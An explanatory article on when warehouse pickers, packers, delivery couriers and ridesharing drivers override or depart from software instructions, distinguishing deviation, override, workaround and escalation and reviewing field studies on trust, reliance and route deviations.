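# Human override of software that directs physical work, and how trust in it changes after failures

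## What automated guidance is and what it means to override it

Automated guidance is software output that specifies a person's next physical action. In a warehouse, it may specify the next item to pick or the size of box for an order. In a delivery van, it usually specifies the next stop, and in a repair workshop it may specify the next part to fit. The software (a warehouse management system, which keeps the stock records and issues tasks, or a route planner) selects the action, but a person carries it out and can do something else instead. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined the choice to follow or override guidance for decades, often in aircraft, ships and process plants.

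### One shift, three workers

At an online retailer, a picker's handheld screen might show an aisle, a shelf and a quantity. She walks there and finds the shelf empty, although the stock record still lists six units. At the packing bench, software has calculated the smallest box for an order from the listed dimensions of each item, but the packer can see that one item is a lamp and that a tight box would crush its shade. The driver who delivers the parcel has a list of stops in a set order, and at the fourth stop a road crew has closed the street.

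Software makers know about such gaps. Microsoft's *Change license plate, split quantity, skip and override location* (2015), a note on an update to its warehouse software, describes a worker who walks to the assigned location and sees that the goods do not fit. Microsoft's *Set up mobile devices for warehouse work*, a manual for a later product, gives the example of a worker who cannot put an order in the staging area at Dock 1 because the previous load is still there.

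Workers also lack some relevant information. The picker does not know which lorry leaves first, or that a colleague is about to enter the same aisle. The driver may not know that the customer at the ninth stop is only at home until three. A worker who overrides the software trusts their own view of one place over a plan based on records of many places, and either can be wrong.

### Forms of guidance, and how binding they are

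The simplest form is a handheld terminal with a screen and a barcode scanner. Voice systems give the location through a headset, and the picker reads aloud a short code posted at the shelf. Pick-to-light systems switch on a lamp at the right shelf and show the quantity beside it, and the picker presses a button when the items are out. Augmented reality glasses display the same information over the worker's view of the aisle. Drivers mostly work from a route app on a phone or a mounted screen.

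Robots can also convey the instruction. De Koster, in *Cobotic Order Picking Systems*, distinguishes robots that pickers ride on from robots that travel alongside them, and compares robots that lead with robots that follow. A leading robot drives to the next shelf and the picker goes after it, while a following robot carries the goods behind the picker. Who leads may affect output. MH&L News' *Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (2024) reported an order-picking experiment in which productivity was 8.3% higher when people led. The researchers interpreted this to mean that a little choice in a task, together with a suitable interface, can raise the output of the whole system. *Picking the best bot* (Ghorashi Khalilabadi, Roy and de Koster, 2025) modelled two policies for which robot a picker works with. Under one, pickers switch between robots as they go, and under the other, each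 picker completes an order with a single robot.

The same product on the same device can give suggestions, defaults and locked steps, which differ in how binding they are. A suggestion leaves the action open, a default stands unless the worker changes it, and a locked step keeps the task from moving on until the worker confirms the instructed action. In the Microsoft manual, a rule about picking the oldest batch first has three settings. Under "None" the worker can take any batch and gets no message. Under "Warn" the worker can still take any batch, but a warning appears if it is not the oldest. Under "Force" a newer batch produces an error message and the worker has to take the oldest. In the Dock 1 problem, the staging location is a default that the worker can change. When the worker enters another location, the software sends the rest of that order or load there too. The company chooses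 these settings for each item on the device's menu and can give different workers different menus, so two pickers with identical handhelds may differ in how far they can depart from the instructions on the screen.

None of these settings physically controls what a worker does. A locked step controls what the system will record as done, and a driver can turn left regardless of what the app displays. Terms for departures from guidance must therefore distinguish what the worker did, what the system allowed and what the system recorded.

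### Deviation, override, workaround and escalation

A **deviation** is any difference between the instructed action and the actual one, whether or not the system permits it and whether or not the worker meant it. A picker who misreads a label and takes the wrong shirt has deviated. An **override** is a deliberate deviation made through a means the system permits, such as a skip button. A **workaround** is a deviation that the worker hides from the system, for example with a false scan or a disabled tool. **Escalation** means passing a disputed or failed instruction to another person with the authority to decide.

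Under these definitions, a software update can turn a deviation into an override. Before an update that Microsoft described in 2015, a worker with goods for several locations had to put them away in a fixed order, and at many steps could not cancel from the handheld. The update added a cancel button, a skip button that brings up the next task, and a way to enter a different location. After the update, a worker who wanted to put a pallet on a roomier rack could override the instruction instead of only deviating from it.

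The driver at the closed street can respond in several ways. If the app has a button for postponing a stop and he presses it, he has overridden the stop order. If there is no such button and he drives on to the fifth stop, he has deviated openly. If he calls the dispatcher and asks what to do, he has escalated. If he reaches the fourth stop by a side street, he has deviated from the directions but not from the stop order. A count of deviations therefore means little until the person counting has decided whether to count turns or stops.

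A packer who takes a bigger box to save effort seems to have a weaker reason than the driver, but the definition doesn't consider motive. If her station accepts the bigger box, she has overridden the instruction, even if the parcel now costs more to send. It is a workaround only if she scans the small box and then fills the big one. Motive is also hard to infer from a log, because the packer with the lamp and the packer in a hurry may both leave the same entry, one size up. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observed deviations on 5.8% of packages in Alibaba's warehouses. They proposed that some came from workers who had information the algorithm lacked, and others from workers who were unwilling or unable to follow the prescription exactly.

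The same logic applies to false location scans. Microsoft's software can require a worker to confirm a location by entering its check digit, a short code that identifies the spot. Suppose the assigned rack is full, the screen accepts no other location, and the worker knows the rack's code by heart. She enters it, puts the pallet in the next bay, and the task closes. Her reason may be as good as the driver's, but the stock record is now false, and the next picker will go to the wrong rack. However, a false record does not prove that a worker used a workaround. In the older Microsoft software, when several locations shared a check digit, a scan registered the first location with that digit, so an honest scan could record the wrong location.

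The picker at the empty shelf is also hard to classify, because she cannot follow the instruction but has not decided against it. She reports a short pick, meaning fewer units than the task required. In the setup listed in IBM's *Pick Exceptions*, the system suggests another location if she enters the code for a short pick and puts the task on hold if she enters the code for missing inventory. Such a report is a deviation with a stated cause. It becomes a workaround if a picker enters the code for an item that is present but awkward to reach. That false report can also make the stock record wrong, since Microsoft's *Set up short picking item reallocation* describes a setting that automatically reduces the recorded stock at that location to zero.

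Workers are not permitted to resolve some problems themselves and have to find someone who can. Microsoft's *Cancel warehouse work for exception handling* lets users with administrator rights cancel work that the system has blocked or that nobody can complete. A picker without those rights has to escalate a stuck task. Microsoft's software also logs exceptions so that managers can track and diagnose them, but a manager may not read an entry until days after the picker needed a decision.

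### Trust is not the same as reliance

Researchers distinguish what a worker thinks of the software from what the worker does with it, such as overriding it. **Trust** is a person's belief that the software will serve their goal when they cannot be sure of the outcome. **Reliance** is what the person does with the software. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the research up to that time, found that earlier definitions had variously made trust an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. The review put these in a sequence in which beliefs about the automation shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In these stricter terms, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour.

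Circumstances can keep people from using automation they trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and cases where engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The reverse can easily happen in guided physical work. A picker may distrust the location on her screen but walk there anyway because the step is locked, so her compliance isn't evidence of trust. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies and found that the average correlation between the two across people was quite low, meaning that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. A company therefore can't learn how often its drivers follow the route by surveying them about trust.

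Trust, whether high or low, is good only when it matches how reliable the software is in the situation at hand. This match is called **calibration**. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in the software's capability. A picker whose trust barely changes when the stock records go from excellent to poor has low resolution. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions, as when a packer trusts the software's choice of which items to pack together but doubts its choice of box size.

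Reliance can go wrong in two ways. **Overreliance** means following guidance, or failing to check it, when it is wrong. **Underreliance** means rejecting guidance that is right. One possible cause of underreliance is **algorithm aversion**, a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after people see the algorithm err. **Trust repair** means words or actions intended to restore trust after a failure.

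An older vocabulary, from Parasuraman and Riley in 1997, has four terms, including use, misuse and disuse. Use means voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, and they found that false alarms commonly cause this. Misuse and disuse can both be serious. As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

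The fourth term, abuse, means that designers automate a function, and managers install it, without due regard for the consequences for human performance. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse tends to leave the operator with whatever role the automation does not fill, and that it can promote both misuse and disuse. Abuse may be the most useful of the four terms for warehouse work, because "use" assumes an operator who can switch the automation off, and a picker on a system-directed shift usually cannot. If a company locks the box size at a bench where the recorded item dimensions are often wrong, calling the packers' false scans "disuse" wrongly blames the packers.

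### Levels of automation

How much of a job software has taken over can be described separately from how people respond to it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard framework. It divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each function can be automated to a different level on a ten-point scale. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At successively higher levels, it suggests one option, acts if the person approves, or acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without regard to the person.

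Automated guidance is unusual on this scale because choosing the action is heavily automated and carrying it out is hardly automated at all. The middle levels describe who makes the final decision before a machine acts, but in picking or driving a person acts, and so can always physically refuse. How much such models predict is also disputed. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that predictions can differ from real-life observations. The levels are useful for describing how a design divides work between people and software, but they are a weak basis for forecasting how often a packer will choose a different box.

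### Four outcomes, and why the override rate is not enough

A worker can follow or override an instruction whether it is right or wrong. Here, an instruction is wrong if another action open to the worker would have served the job better in the actual situation. In an invented example, 5 of 100 instructions are wrong, and the worker overrides 3 of them, along with 4 of the 95 right ones.

| | Followed | Overridden | Total |
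|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction right | 91 | 4 (underreliance) | 95 |
| Instruction wrong | 2 (overreliance) | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The override rate is 7%. Suppose, generously, that every override of a wrong instruction leads to the right action. If the worker had followed every instruction, 5 actions in 100 would have been mistaken. With the overrides, 6 are mistaken, because the worker caught 3 of the 5 wrong instructions (60%) but followed the other 2 and replaced 4 right ones.

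Other workers could reach the same 7% with very different results. Someone who overrode all 5 wrong instructions and 2 right ones would leave 2 mistakes, while someone who followed all 5 wrong instructions and overrode 7 right ones would leave 12. Counting mistakes is still not enough to judge whether overriding helped, because some are more serious than others. A pallet on a rack that cannot hold it may matter far more than four oversized boxes.

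A system's log normally supplies only the bottom row of the table, and workarounds distort even that, because the log records a false scan as an instruction followed. To fill in the other rows, someone has to judge each instruction against the facts or run an experiment that shows what would have happened without the override. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran such a field experiment on pricing, which is office work, with 32,000 products in 12 countries. They blocked some of the price changes that staff proposed and compared results with and without the human intervention. To limit the business risk, they blocked only proposals that an algorithm expected to do worse than the rest, so their comparison covers only the least promising overrides.

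## Why warehouse workers and drivers depart from instructions

Workers depart from software's instructions for at least five reasons. They may know something the software does not, or the instruction may take more effort than the alternative. It may contradict their past experience or what their colleagues are doing. The software may also serve a goal they do not share. A company should respond to each reason differently, because retraining a packer will not help if the problem is a wrong measurement in the item records.

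Evidence from pickers gives some reason to doubt that a general dislike of taking orders from software explains many deviations. In a 15-day field experiment at an Alibaba warehouse where workers pick products from lists, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) compared algorithmic with human assignment of tasks in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*. According to UCLA Anderson Review, workers considered the process fairer, and were more productive, when an algorithm seemed to be running it. The experiment was about who assigns the work, so the same pickers may still have objected to particular instructions. *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy* points out that central planning can also erode pickers' sense of autonomy.

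### The worker knows something the software does not

Packing software works from recorded data about each product. *Some of Cainiao's Most Important Work Starts 11.12*, an article on Alibaba's news site Alizila, describes a system from Cainiao, the company's logistics division. Sellers enter the length, height and width of their products. For each new order, the software suggests a box, which items to combine and the order in which to pack them. The packer handles the items themselves, so she may notice that a height was mistyped, that a coat can be squashed flat or that a lampshade is rigid.

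In their study of Alibaba's packers, Sun and colleagues call a departure an information deviation if the worker uses information the algorithm lacks to find a better solution. For example, a packer who puts a lamp in a larger box than recommended makes an information deviation if the shade would have broken in the smaller one.

Sometimes the missing information makes an instruction impossible to follow. Goslinga's Delft thesis, *A Two-Stage 3D Bin Packing Algorithm* (2022), describes how the online supermarket Picnic assigned groceries to totes and bags by volume. An item can have a small enough volume for a container but still be too long to fit. Suppose the software assigns a box of kitchen foil, 50 cm long and 5 cm square at the end, to a crate measuring 30 by 20 by 20 cm inside. The box takes up only 1.25 of the crate's 12 litres, but it sticks out because the longest straight line inside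 the crate is about 41 cm.

Picnic tried to prevent such cases by filling no tote beyond 85% of its volume. The margin helps when many small items leave gaps between them, but it does not help with the foil, and Goslinga found that workers still sometimes received instructions for packings that could not fit. His proposed algorithm checks an article's width, height and length before placing it in a bag. A company can supply this kind of information in advance, but it would have more difficulty supplying information about recent events, such as an oil spill in an aisle ten minutes ago.

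Workers with better information do not always make better decisions. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes two studies of office work that illustrate this. In one, a field experiment at a US chain of automotive spare parts shops, Kesavan and colleagues found that letting people adjust the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. Products with little sales history were among those that benefited most, probably because the algorithm had little data on them.

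In three experiments on predicting demand, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that participants tended to mix their own prediction and the algorithm's in constant proportions, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when their own information was valuable, and not closely enough when it wasn't. A packer who knows that some lamps are easily crushed would make a similar mistake if she went up one box size for every order with a lamp in it, including sturdy metal desk lamps.

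### The instruction takes more effort

A packing algorithm designed to minimize wasted space can produce arrangements that are difficult to pack. The packer may have to lay the flat items down first, stand a bottle in one corner and turn the last carton on its side before the lid will close. A larger box can be packed much less carefully. Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, an account of the Alibaba study from one researcher's university, says that workers may not arrange items as instructed when an order contains many items or unusually shaped ones.

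Sun and colleagues call these departures complexity deviations, and attribute them to workers' aversion to following the prescription exactly, their inability to do so, or their use of discretion. The term therefore covers both a packer who cannot work out the arrangement and one who could but doesn't think the saved cardboard is worth the trouble.

Information and complexity deviations can both end with a larger box, so the box alone does not show why the worker deviated. A deviation counts as an information deviation only if the worker's solution is better than the algorithm's because of something she knows. Sun and colleagues proposed the two mechanisms and reported evidence that each produces its own type of deviation. In principle, the patterns across many packages should differ too. Deviations caused by wrong measurements should cluster on particular products, even in orders of one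 or two items, while those caused by effort should become more common as orders get larger and shapes more awkward.

Across both types, workers deviated on 5.8% of packages, which made those packages take longer to pack. Workers most often switched to a larger box than the software recommended, and Sun and colleagues count the added material cost and environmental impact as well as the lost time. An information deviation could still be right despite being slow, because packing time does not capture the value of a lamp arriving intact.

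### What happened when Alibaba changed the instructions

Sun and colleagues tested a remedy that changed the algorithm but not the workers' discretion. The new version uses machine learning to predict which packages a worker is likely to switch to a larger box and, according to Olin Business School, prescribes a larger box for them from the start. The company may spend more on cardboard, but it should save more through fewer packing delays. The delays presumably arise because a packer tries the small box, gives up, fetches another and starts again.

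The experiment ran from August 27 to September 9, 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned orders to either the new algorithm or Alibaba's original one. Awkward orders take longer to pack under any algorithm, but random assignment should give both groups similar shares of them, so a difference in packing time can be attributed to the algorithm.

Sun and colleagues report in *Management Science* that workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of targeted packages under the new algorithm, down from 29.5% under the original. Average packing time for those packages fell by 4.5%. The average saving across all packages in the warehouse was presumably smaller, since the new algorithm left the other instructions unchanged.

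A summary of the study by Sun and colleagues on the website of Northwestern University's Kellogg School gives different figures, 30.1% and 24.5%. It describes them as the probability that workers deviate, a broader measure than switching to a larger box. These figures probably come from an early draft, because the 2020 working paper already contains the published ones. The conclusion is much the same either way, since the fall is 5.6 percentage points in the summary and 5.7 in the published figures.

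The prediction model clearly identified the right sort of package. Under the original algorithm, workers switched to a larger box on 29.5% of targeted packages, about five times the rate of all deviations across all packages. The fall in switching is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because a packer who would have rejected the small box is now told to use the larger one and complies without changing her behaviour. The time saved is more informative, because relabelling a deviation as compliance would not make anyone faster.

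The original algorithm was designed to use box volume well and did not account for how people would respond to a hard packing task. For some orders, a bigger box was better for Alibaba once packing time was counted. The packers who chose bigger boxes may only have wanted an easier job, but their choices contained information about packing time that the algorithm had left out.

Olin Business School estimates that the new algorithm could save more than $2.6 million a year across the company, but the two-week experiment did not measure that figure. Sun and colleagues' listed affiliations show that one of the four researchers worked at Cainiao. Workers still switched to a larger box for nearly a quarter of the targeted packages, so the new algorithm anticipated only some of their choices.

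### Routes that are hard to follow

Effort also matters when software tells a picker how to walk through the warehouse. An optimal route is the shortest path past all the items on her list, but it can look strange on the floor. It may send her a few metres into one aisle and back out, past the next aisle, and all the way through a third. Many warehouses instead use a heuristic, a simple rule that gives a reasonable route. A common one is to walk the full length of every aisle that contains an item, going up one and down the next.

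An optimal route might lose its advantage in practice if pickers often stray from it. To examine this, Elbert, Franzke and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of human behavior on the efficiency of routing policies*, used a literature review and an exploratory case study to identify the behaviour that leads pickers to deviate. They then built an agent-based simulation, in which each picker moves separately according to set rules, and compared routing policies when the simulated pickers strayed. Optimal routing kept its advantage, and they recommended it for most real-world scenarios.

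In an invented example, two parallel aisles are 30 m long and 5 m apart. A picker starts and finishes at the front of the left aisle and needs one item from each aisle, both 5 m from the front. The heuristic route takes her up the left aisle, across, down the right aisle and back to the start, a total of 70 m. On the optimal route, she walks only as far as the item in each aisle and returns to the front, for a total of 30 m.

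If she forgets to turn round on some tours and walks straight through, as the heuristic would have told her to, those tours are 70 m long. If this happens on a share *p* of her tours, her average distance is 30 + 40*p* metres, which is still shorter than the heuristic's 70 m unless she forgets every time. The heuristic can be better only if confusion makes her walk farther than 70 m. For example, if a lapse makes her miss an item and go back for it, and the tour is then 100 m long, her average is 30 + 70*p* metres, and the heuristic gives a shorter average once she lapses on more than four tours in seven.

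The difference between the heuristic and optimal routes also depends on where items are stored. If each aisle has another item 25 m from the front, the shortest path is to walk straight through both aisles, so both routes are the same 70 m. A warehouse that arranges its goods to suit a simple routing rule can therefore use that rule with very little extra walking.

De Lombaert, Leroy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the earlier claim in *When practice catches up with planning*, using an agent-based simulation meant to reflect current warehouse practice more closely, including how different picking policies interact. For example, they applied each routing heuristic in the storage environment where it works best. They concluded that heuristics perform well enough to be viable alternatives to optimal routing. They also cite earlier research that found heuristics demand less mental effort from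 pickers.

The two conclusions are closer than they may sound. Elbert and colleagues found that optimal routing can still outperform heuristics when pickers deviate, but a well-matched heuristic can come close enough that a manager might prefer the route people find easier. De Lombaert and colleagues make a good case against choosing the shortest path by default. But both comparisons come from simulations, and Elbert's group chose a range of deviation probabilities instead of measuring how often pickers strayed. Such models can estimate how much a given rate of deviation would reduce efficiency, but not how common deviations are in real warehouses.

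Workers sometimes leave a planned route for practical reasons rather than out of confusion. When a colleague's trolley blocks a narrow aisle, a picker can wait, or go round and return later. Going round may well be quicker, but software that plans each route as if the picker were alone will not have allowed for the blockage. Delivery drivers have similar reasons to deviate, such as traffic and parking.

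### Past experience contradicts the instruction

Ridesharing drivers have to decide where to wait between passengers. Some platforms recommend a location, usually without requiring drivers to go there. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied the rollout of these recommendations on a large ridesharing platform in Asia, using detailed records of drivers' tasks and driver surveys.

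Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that did not match their past experience of that location at that time, which Liu and colleagues call contextual experience. This reluctance is narrower than general distrust of the app. A driver who has waited by the hospital at six in the evening and got no work may ignore advice to wait there at that hour but still accept it at noon.

A driver's experience can give him good reason to refuse an instruction. He may know that the taxi rank by the hospital fills up at six, or that security guards move waiting cars on. But his experience is also a small sample. Suppose that waiting at the hospital at six brings a quick ride on 70% of evenings. About 22% of drivers who had tried it three times would have failed to get a quick ride at least twice, so their experience would contradict good advice.

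The error can also last, because a driver who stops going to the hospital never finds out that he was unlucky. The platform has less of this problem because it has records from many drivers, but its averages may not reflect his circumstances. For example, a driver whose car is too small for the families who wait there could be right to go elsewhere, even when the recommendation suits most of the fleet.

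Liu and colleagues report that drivers were more willing overall to use the algorithm's recommendations if it had given them good results or if they had more driving experience. However, drivers who remembered a bad experience at a particular place and hour were less likely to go there when told to.

Liu and colleagues describe the drivers' resistance as algorithm aversion. Strictly, the term applies only if the algorithm would have done at least as well as the driver. That is hard to establish here because a recommendation can be good for the platform but bad for the driver. Laboratory experiments on algorithm aversion can score every choice against a single goal, but a driver's earnings and a fleet's efficiency are separate measures.

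### Colleagues do something else

Drivers were also less likely to follow a recommendation when their peers' actions contradicted it, which Liu and colleagues call herding. Drivers tended to copy other drivers' choice of location, especially when they were uncertain, but more experienced drivers did this less.

Copying other people is sensible in many situations. If a new driver sees a dozen cars heading for the concert hall, he can reasonably guess that someone knows when the concert ends. But one driver may have known something and the rest may have followed, in which case the new driver is relying on a single guess that he cannot check.

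When more drivers wait in the same place, each waits longer for a passenger. An algorithm meant to spread drivers out will therefore often recommend places where few of them are. A driver who judges the advice by where his colleagues go will find it least convincing when it sends him away from them, as intended.

Drivers sometimes act together on purpose, which is different from herding. *Idle wage as a tool to regulate the relationship between ride-hailing platforms* (2024), a paper on how platforms might pay drivers for time without a passenger, cites research showing that drivers coordinate to create sudden shortages, which push up the fare. These drivers depart from what the platform wants because they understand the pricing system well, so better explanations of the recommendations would do little to change their minds.

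### The software serves a goal the worker does not share

Some instructions help the company but hurt the person who receives them. In ridesharing, for example, the platform wants drivers spread across a city, while each driver wants the best chance of a fare. Liu and colleagues note that algorithms with system-wide objectives can misalign incentives and confuse the people meant to use them.

An app's instruction can conflict with a driver's interest even when the algorithm makes no mistake. In a simple example, ten drivers are waiting at a station where eight riders will appear in the next hour, and there is a 60% chance that one rider will appear in a nearby suburb. Each driver can serve one rider in that hour, and all fares are equal. If everyone stays at the station, the drivers complete eight rides, and each has an 80% chance of getting one. If the app sends one driver to the suburb,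 the expected total rises to 8.6 rides, but that driver's chance of getting a ride falls to 60%.

| | All ten stay at the station | One driver goes to the suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rides, whole fleet | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| Chance of a ride, each driver at the station | 80% | 89% |
| Chance of a ride, the driver in the suburb | – | 60% |

The driver who goes to the suburb cuts his chance of a ride from 80% to 60%, while the nine who stay improve theirs. The advice is therefore bad for him but good for the fleet. If the app shared the suburban trips equally, each driver would average 0.86 rides an hour over time, compared with 0.80 if everyone stayed. But whenever a driver's turn came, he would still do better that hour by staying at the station. He also sees his own empty hour in the suburb but not the rides that other drivers gained from his absence.

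In this example, a bonus worth more than a fifth of a fare, paid whether or not a rider appears, would close the gap and make the suburb the better choice for the driver. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (2021) describes a product that works on this principle. Under the platform's older system, the behaviour that earned drivers the most, the behaviour the platform rewarded and the behaviour that produced the most rides did not match. The replacement shows the driver a marked area with a fixed bonus, so he knows what he will get for going there. The paper is the platform's own account of its product, but its diagnosis is persuasive. It argues that improving the pricing algorithm could not have solved the problem alone. The station example supports this, since a more accurate forecast for the suburb would not change the driver's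 60%.

Drivers may also suspect the platform of misleading them. *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers* (2022) reports that some drivers believed the platform withheld real-time information about busy areas to move them to a particular location. Such a belief can affect what drivers do even if it is false. Drivers may find it hard to distinguish dishonest advice from advice that helps the fleet at their expense, particularly if the app presents it as a tip for earning more. The paper recommends that platforms share accurate and unbiased information in real time so that trust can develop.

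Warehouse workers can face the same conflict, although they usually have less freedom to refuse than ridesharing drivers. Software might send a picker on a longer route to keep an aisle clear for two colleagues. If her manager judges her by items picked per hour, the detour speeds up their work but lowers her score. Workers can also come to resist the performance measures themselves, as Cheon and Erickson (2025) describe at Amazon's fulfilment centres in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*.

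## Whether departures from delivery routes help

A driver can have a good reason for leaving the planned order of stops and still end up with a slower route. Whether the change helps depends on what the plan takes into account and how the planned order would have worked on the same streets that day. Studies of delivery records disagree, partly because some treat the calculated route as the standard and others the driver's route.

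### How a route planner works, and what it leaves out

Most route planners start from the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route, in distance, time or cost, that visits every stop once. Suppose a van with five parcels is on a straight east-west road. Ann lives 1 km east of the van, Carl 5 km east and Eve 6 km east. Ben lives 2 km west, and Dan's shop is 10 km west. The driver can finish anywhere.

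A driver who always goes to the nearest remaining stop visits Ann, Ben, Carl, Eve and Dan, in that order, and drives 28 km. The shortest route is 22 km and covers all three eastern stops before turning west. After Ann, it goes 4 km to Carl, even though Ben is only 3 km away. This saves 6 km over the whole route, although it looks like a mistake to a driver at Ann's.

A computer can check all 120 possible orders of five stops, but twenty stops can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so planners for long routes usually rely on methods that find a good route quickly without proving it is the best.

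Other facts can make the 22 km route a bad choice. If Dan's shop closes before the van gets there, the driver has to go west first, and the shortest route becomes 26 km. If Ben's parcel is stacked in front of Carl's, the driver has to move boxes at Carl's door. Three minutes of moving boxes takes as long as driving 1.5 km at 30 km/h.

Many planners can take account of opening hours if someone has entered them. Other information is harder to supply. In *Courier-oriented route optimization for last-mile delivery at Deutsche Post*, Arikan and Witt, who work as researchers at the German parcel service, report that experienced couriers know where to park, when to call on certain businesses and which neighbours to try when nobody is home. They consider this knowledge almost impossible to collect and keep up to date.

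### Couriers in Shanghai prefer the nearest stop

*Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) compares couriers' routes with calculated ones, using records of 1.4 million parcel deliveries in Shanghai. The records cover six months of work by 1,733 couriers for Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company.

The researchers first trained a model to predict how long a courier would take to travel between two stops and hand over the parcel, given the locations, the hour and the day of the week. They then calculated the order of stops with the lowest predicted total time. After each delivery, they recalculated the best order for the remaining stops and noted whether the courier's next stop matched it. The final analysis covers 54,390 routes of 3 to 19 stops, because longer routes took too long to solve exactly.

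Couriers went to the calculated next stop 47% of the time. With two parcels left, they did so 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With 14 or more left, they did so less than 30% of the time, compared with at most about 7% expected by chance.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul fitted a choice model to find out what drew couriers away from the calculated stop. The model estimates how much each feature of a stop raises or lowers the chance that a courier goes there next. Couriers were 1.65 times as likely to choose the calculated stop as an otherwise similar one. Distance had more influence than either the calculation or predicted time. According to the model, couriers would prefer an alternative once the calculated stop was about 37% further away in both distance and time. Carl's house, a third further from Ann's than Ben's is, would be close to that point. Couriers preferred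 nearby stops more strongly in the evening rush hour and when many parcels remained, and less strongly when they had more experience.

On average, the routes that couriers drove were predicted to take 91% longer than the calculated optimum. The median excess was lower, at 54%, because a minority of very inefficient routes pulled the average up. Only 6.2% of routes matched or beat the optimum. Experience seems mainly to have helped couriers avoid the worst routes. The average excess was 83% for experienced couriers and 125% for inexperienced ones, but the medians were almost identical, at 54% and 55%.

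Traffic jams that the model could not predict probably do not explain most of the departures. If couriers had chosen slow-looking routes to avoid jams they could see, the routes with the most predicted extra time should have tended to finish faster than predicted. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul found no such correlation. The median route also took 51% longer than the model predicted for the order the courier chose. These results provide little evidence about the role of parking or when customers are in.

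The study's main limitation is that Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul calculated the optimal routes themselves and did not know what guidance, if any, the couriers saw. A courier who drove to the nearest stop may have been ignoring an instruction, following a different one or working without one. The 47% is therefore not a compliance rate, but the study does show how couriers choose their next stop, which is useful for designing routes they will be willing to follow.

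The 91% probably also overstates what better routes would save. The solver picks the order with the lowest predicted time, so it tends to choose journeys whose times the prediction model has underestimated. The calculation left out delivery windows, so some of the "optimal" routes may have reached an office after it closed.

### Soft drinks deliveries out of planned order

*Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery* (Li and Phillips, 2018), an MIT project, compared a large soft drinks company's planned routes with what its drivers did. The data covered 55,525 routes in the United States and Mexico over a year. Drivers departed from the planned order on 75.1% of them.

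Some later papers, including Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul's, give this figure as three in four deliveries. However, Li and Phillips counted routes, and a route with a single pair of swapped stops counts as a deviation. On the routes that deviated, about 55% of the segments between stops were out of sequence. That is roughly 42% of segments across all routes, if each route has equal weight.

| | United States | Mexico |
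|---|---|---|
| Routes | 47,881 | 7,644 |
| Average stops per route | 12.8 | 17.9 |
| Routes that deviated from the planned order | 79.8% | 45.8% |
| Segments out of sequence, on those routes | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| Extra distance, on those routes | 1.7% | 12.1% |

Li and Phillips measured the extra distance in straight lines between stops, to separate the order of stops from the choice of streets. American drivers deviated more often than drivers in Mexico, but each of their deviating routes added much less distance.

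Drivers were more likely to deviate on routes with more customers, or with customers in more postcodes, and the route's location also helped to predict deviation. The best models correctly classified 84% of American routes and 71% of Mexican ones. They improved less on simple guessing in the United States, where guessing that drivers would deviate from every route would be right about 80% of the time. In Mexico, guessing that drivers would never deviate would be right only 54% of the time.

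Li and Phillips concluded that the deviations did not add economic value. In Mexico, the drivers' reasons would have to justify a substantial 12% increase in distance. The American evidence is weaker because the average route was about 107 km, so the 1.7% increase was less than 2 km. A driver could make up for that by avoiding one failed delivery or a long search for parking, but distance data alone cannot show whether this happened.

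### Drivers' routes as knowledge to learn from

Other researchers start from the opposite assumption, that experienced drivers' routes contain information the planning software lacks. In 2021, Amazon and MIT ran a competition, the Last-Mile Routing Research Challenge, to build software that orders stops as good drivers do. *A Contextual Framework for Learning Routing Experiences in Last-mile Delivery* (Sun and Arslan, 2024) describes the competition's data: 6,112 driven routes from 17 depots in and around five American cities. Operational experts had rated each route high, medium or low in quality, and the aim was to produce routes similar to the high-quality ones.

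In Amazon's data, each customer belongs to a small zone, and drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next. They stayed in the same zone on 85.2% of moves between consecutive stops. A planner that minimizes only travel time might cross into another zone for one nearby house and come back later. The method that took third place discourages this by changing the travel times before planning the route. It leaves times within a zone unchanged, multiplies those between zones with very similar codes by 10, and multiplies most others by 100. Sun and Arslan later refined these penalties by counting the moves drivers had made between zones, which improved the average score by 22.5% on routes not used to set the penalties.

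The score measures how closely a route resembles the one the driver took. An exact copy scores zero, and a route with the stops in a different order scores worse even if its length and duration are the same. A good score therefore shows that software can imitate drivers, but not that doing so saves time. The experts' ratings are some evidence that the imitated routes were good, but they cannot show how much longer the calculated route would have taken.

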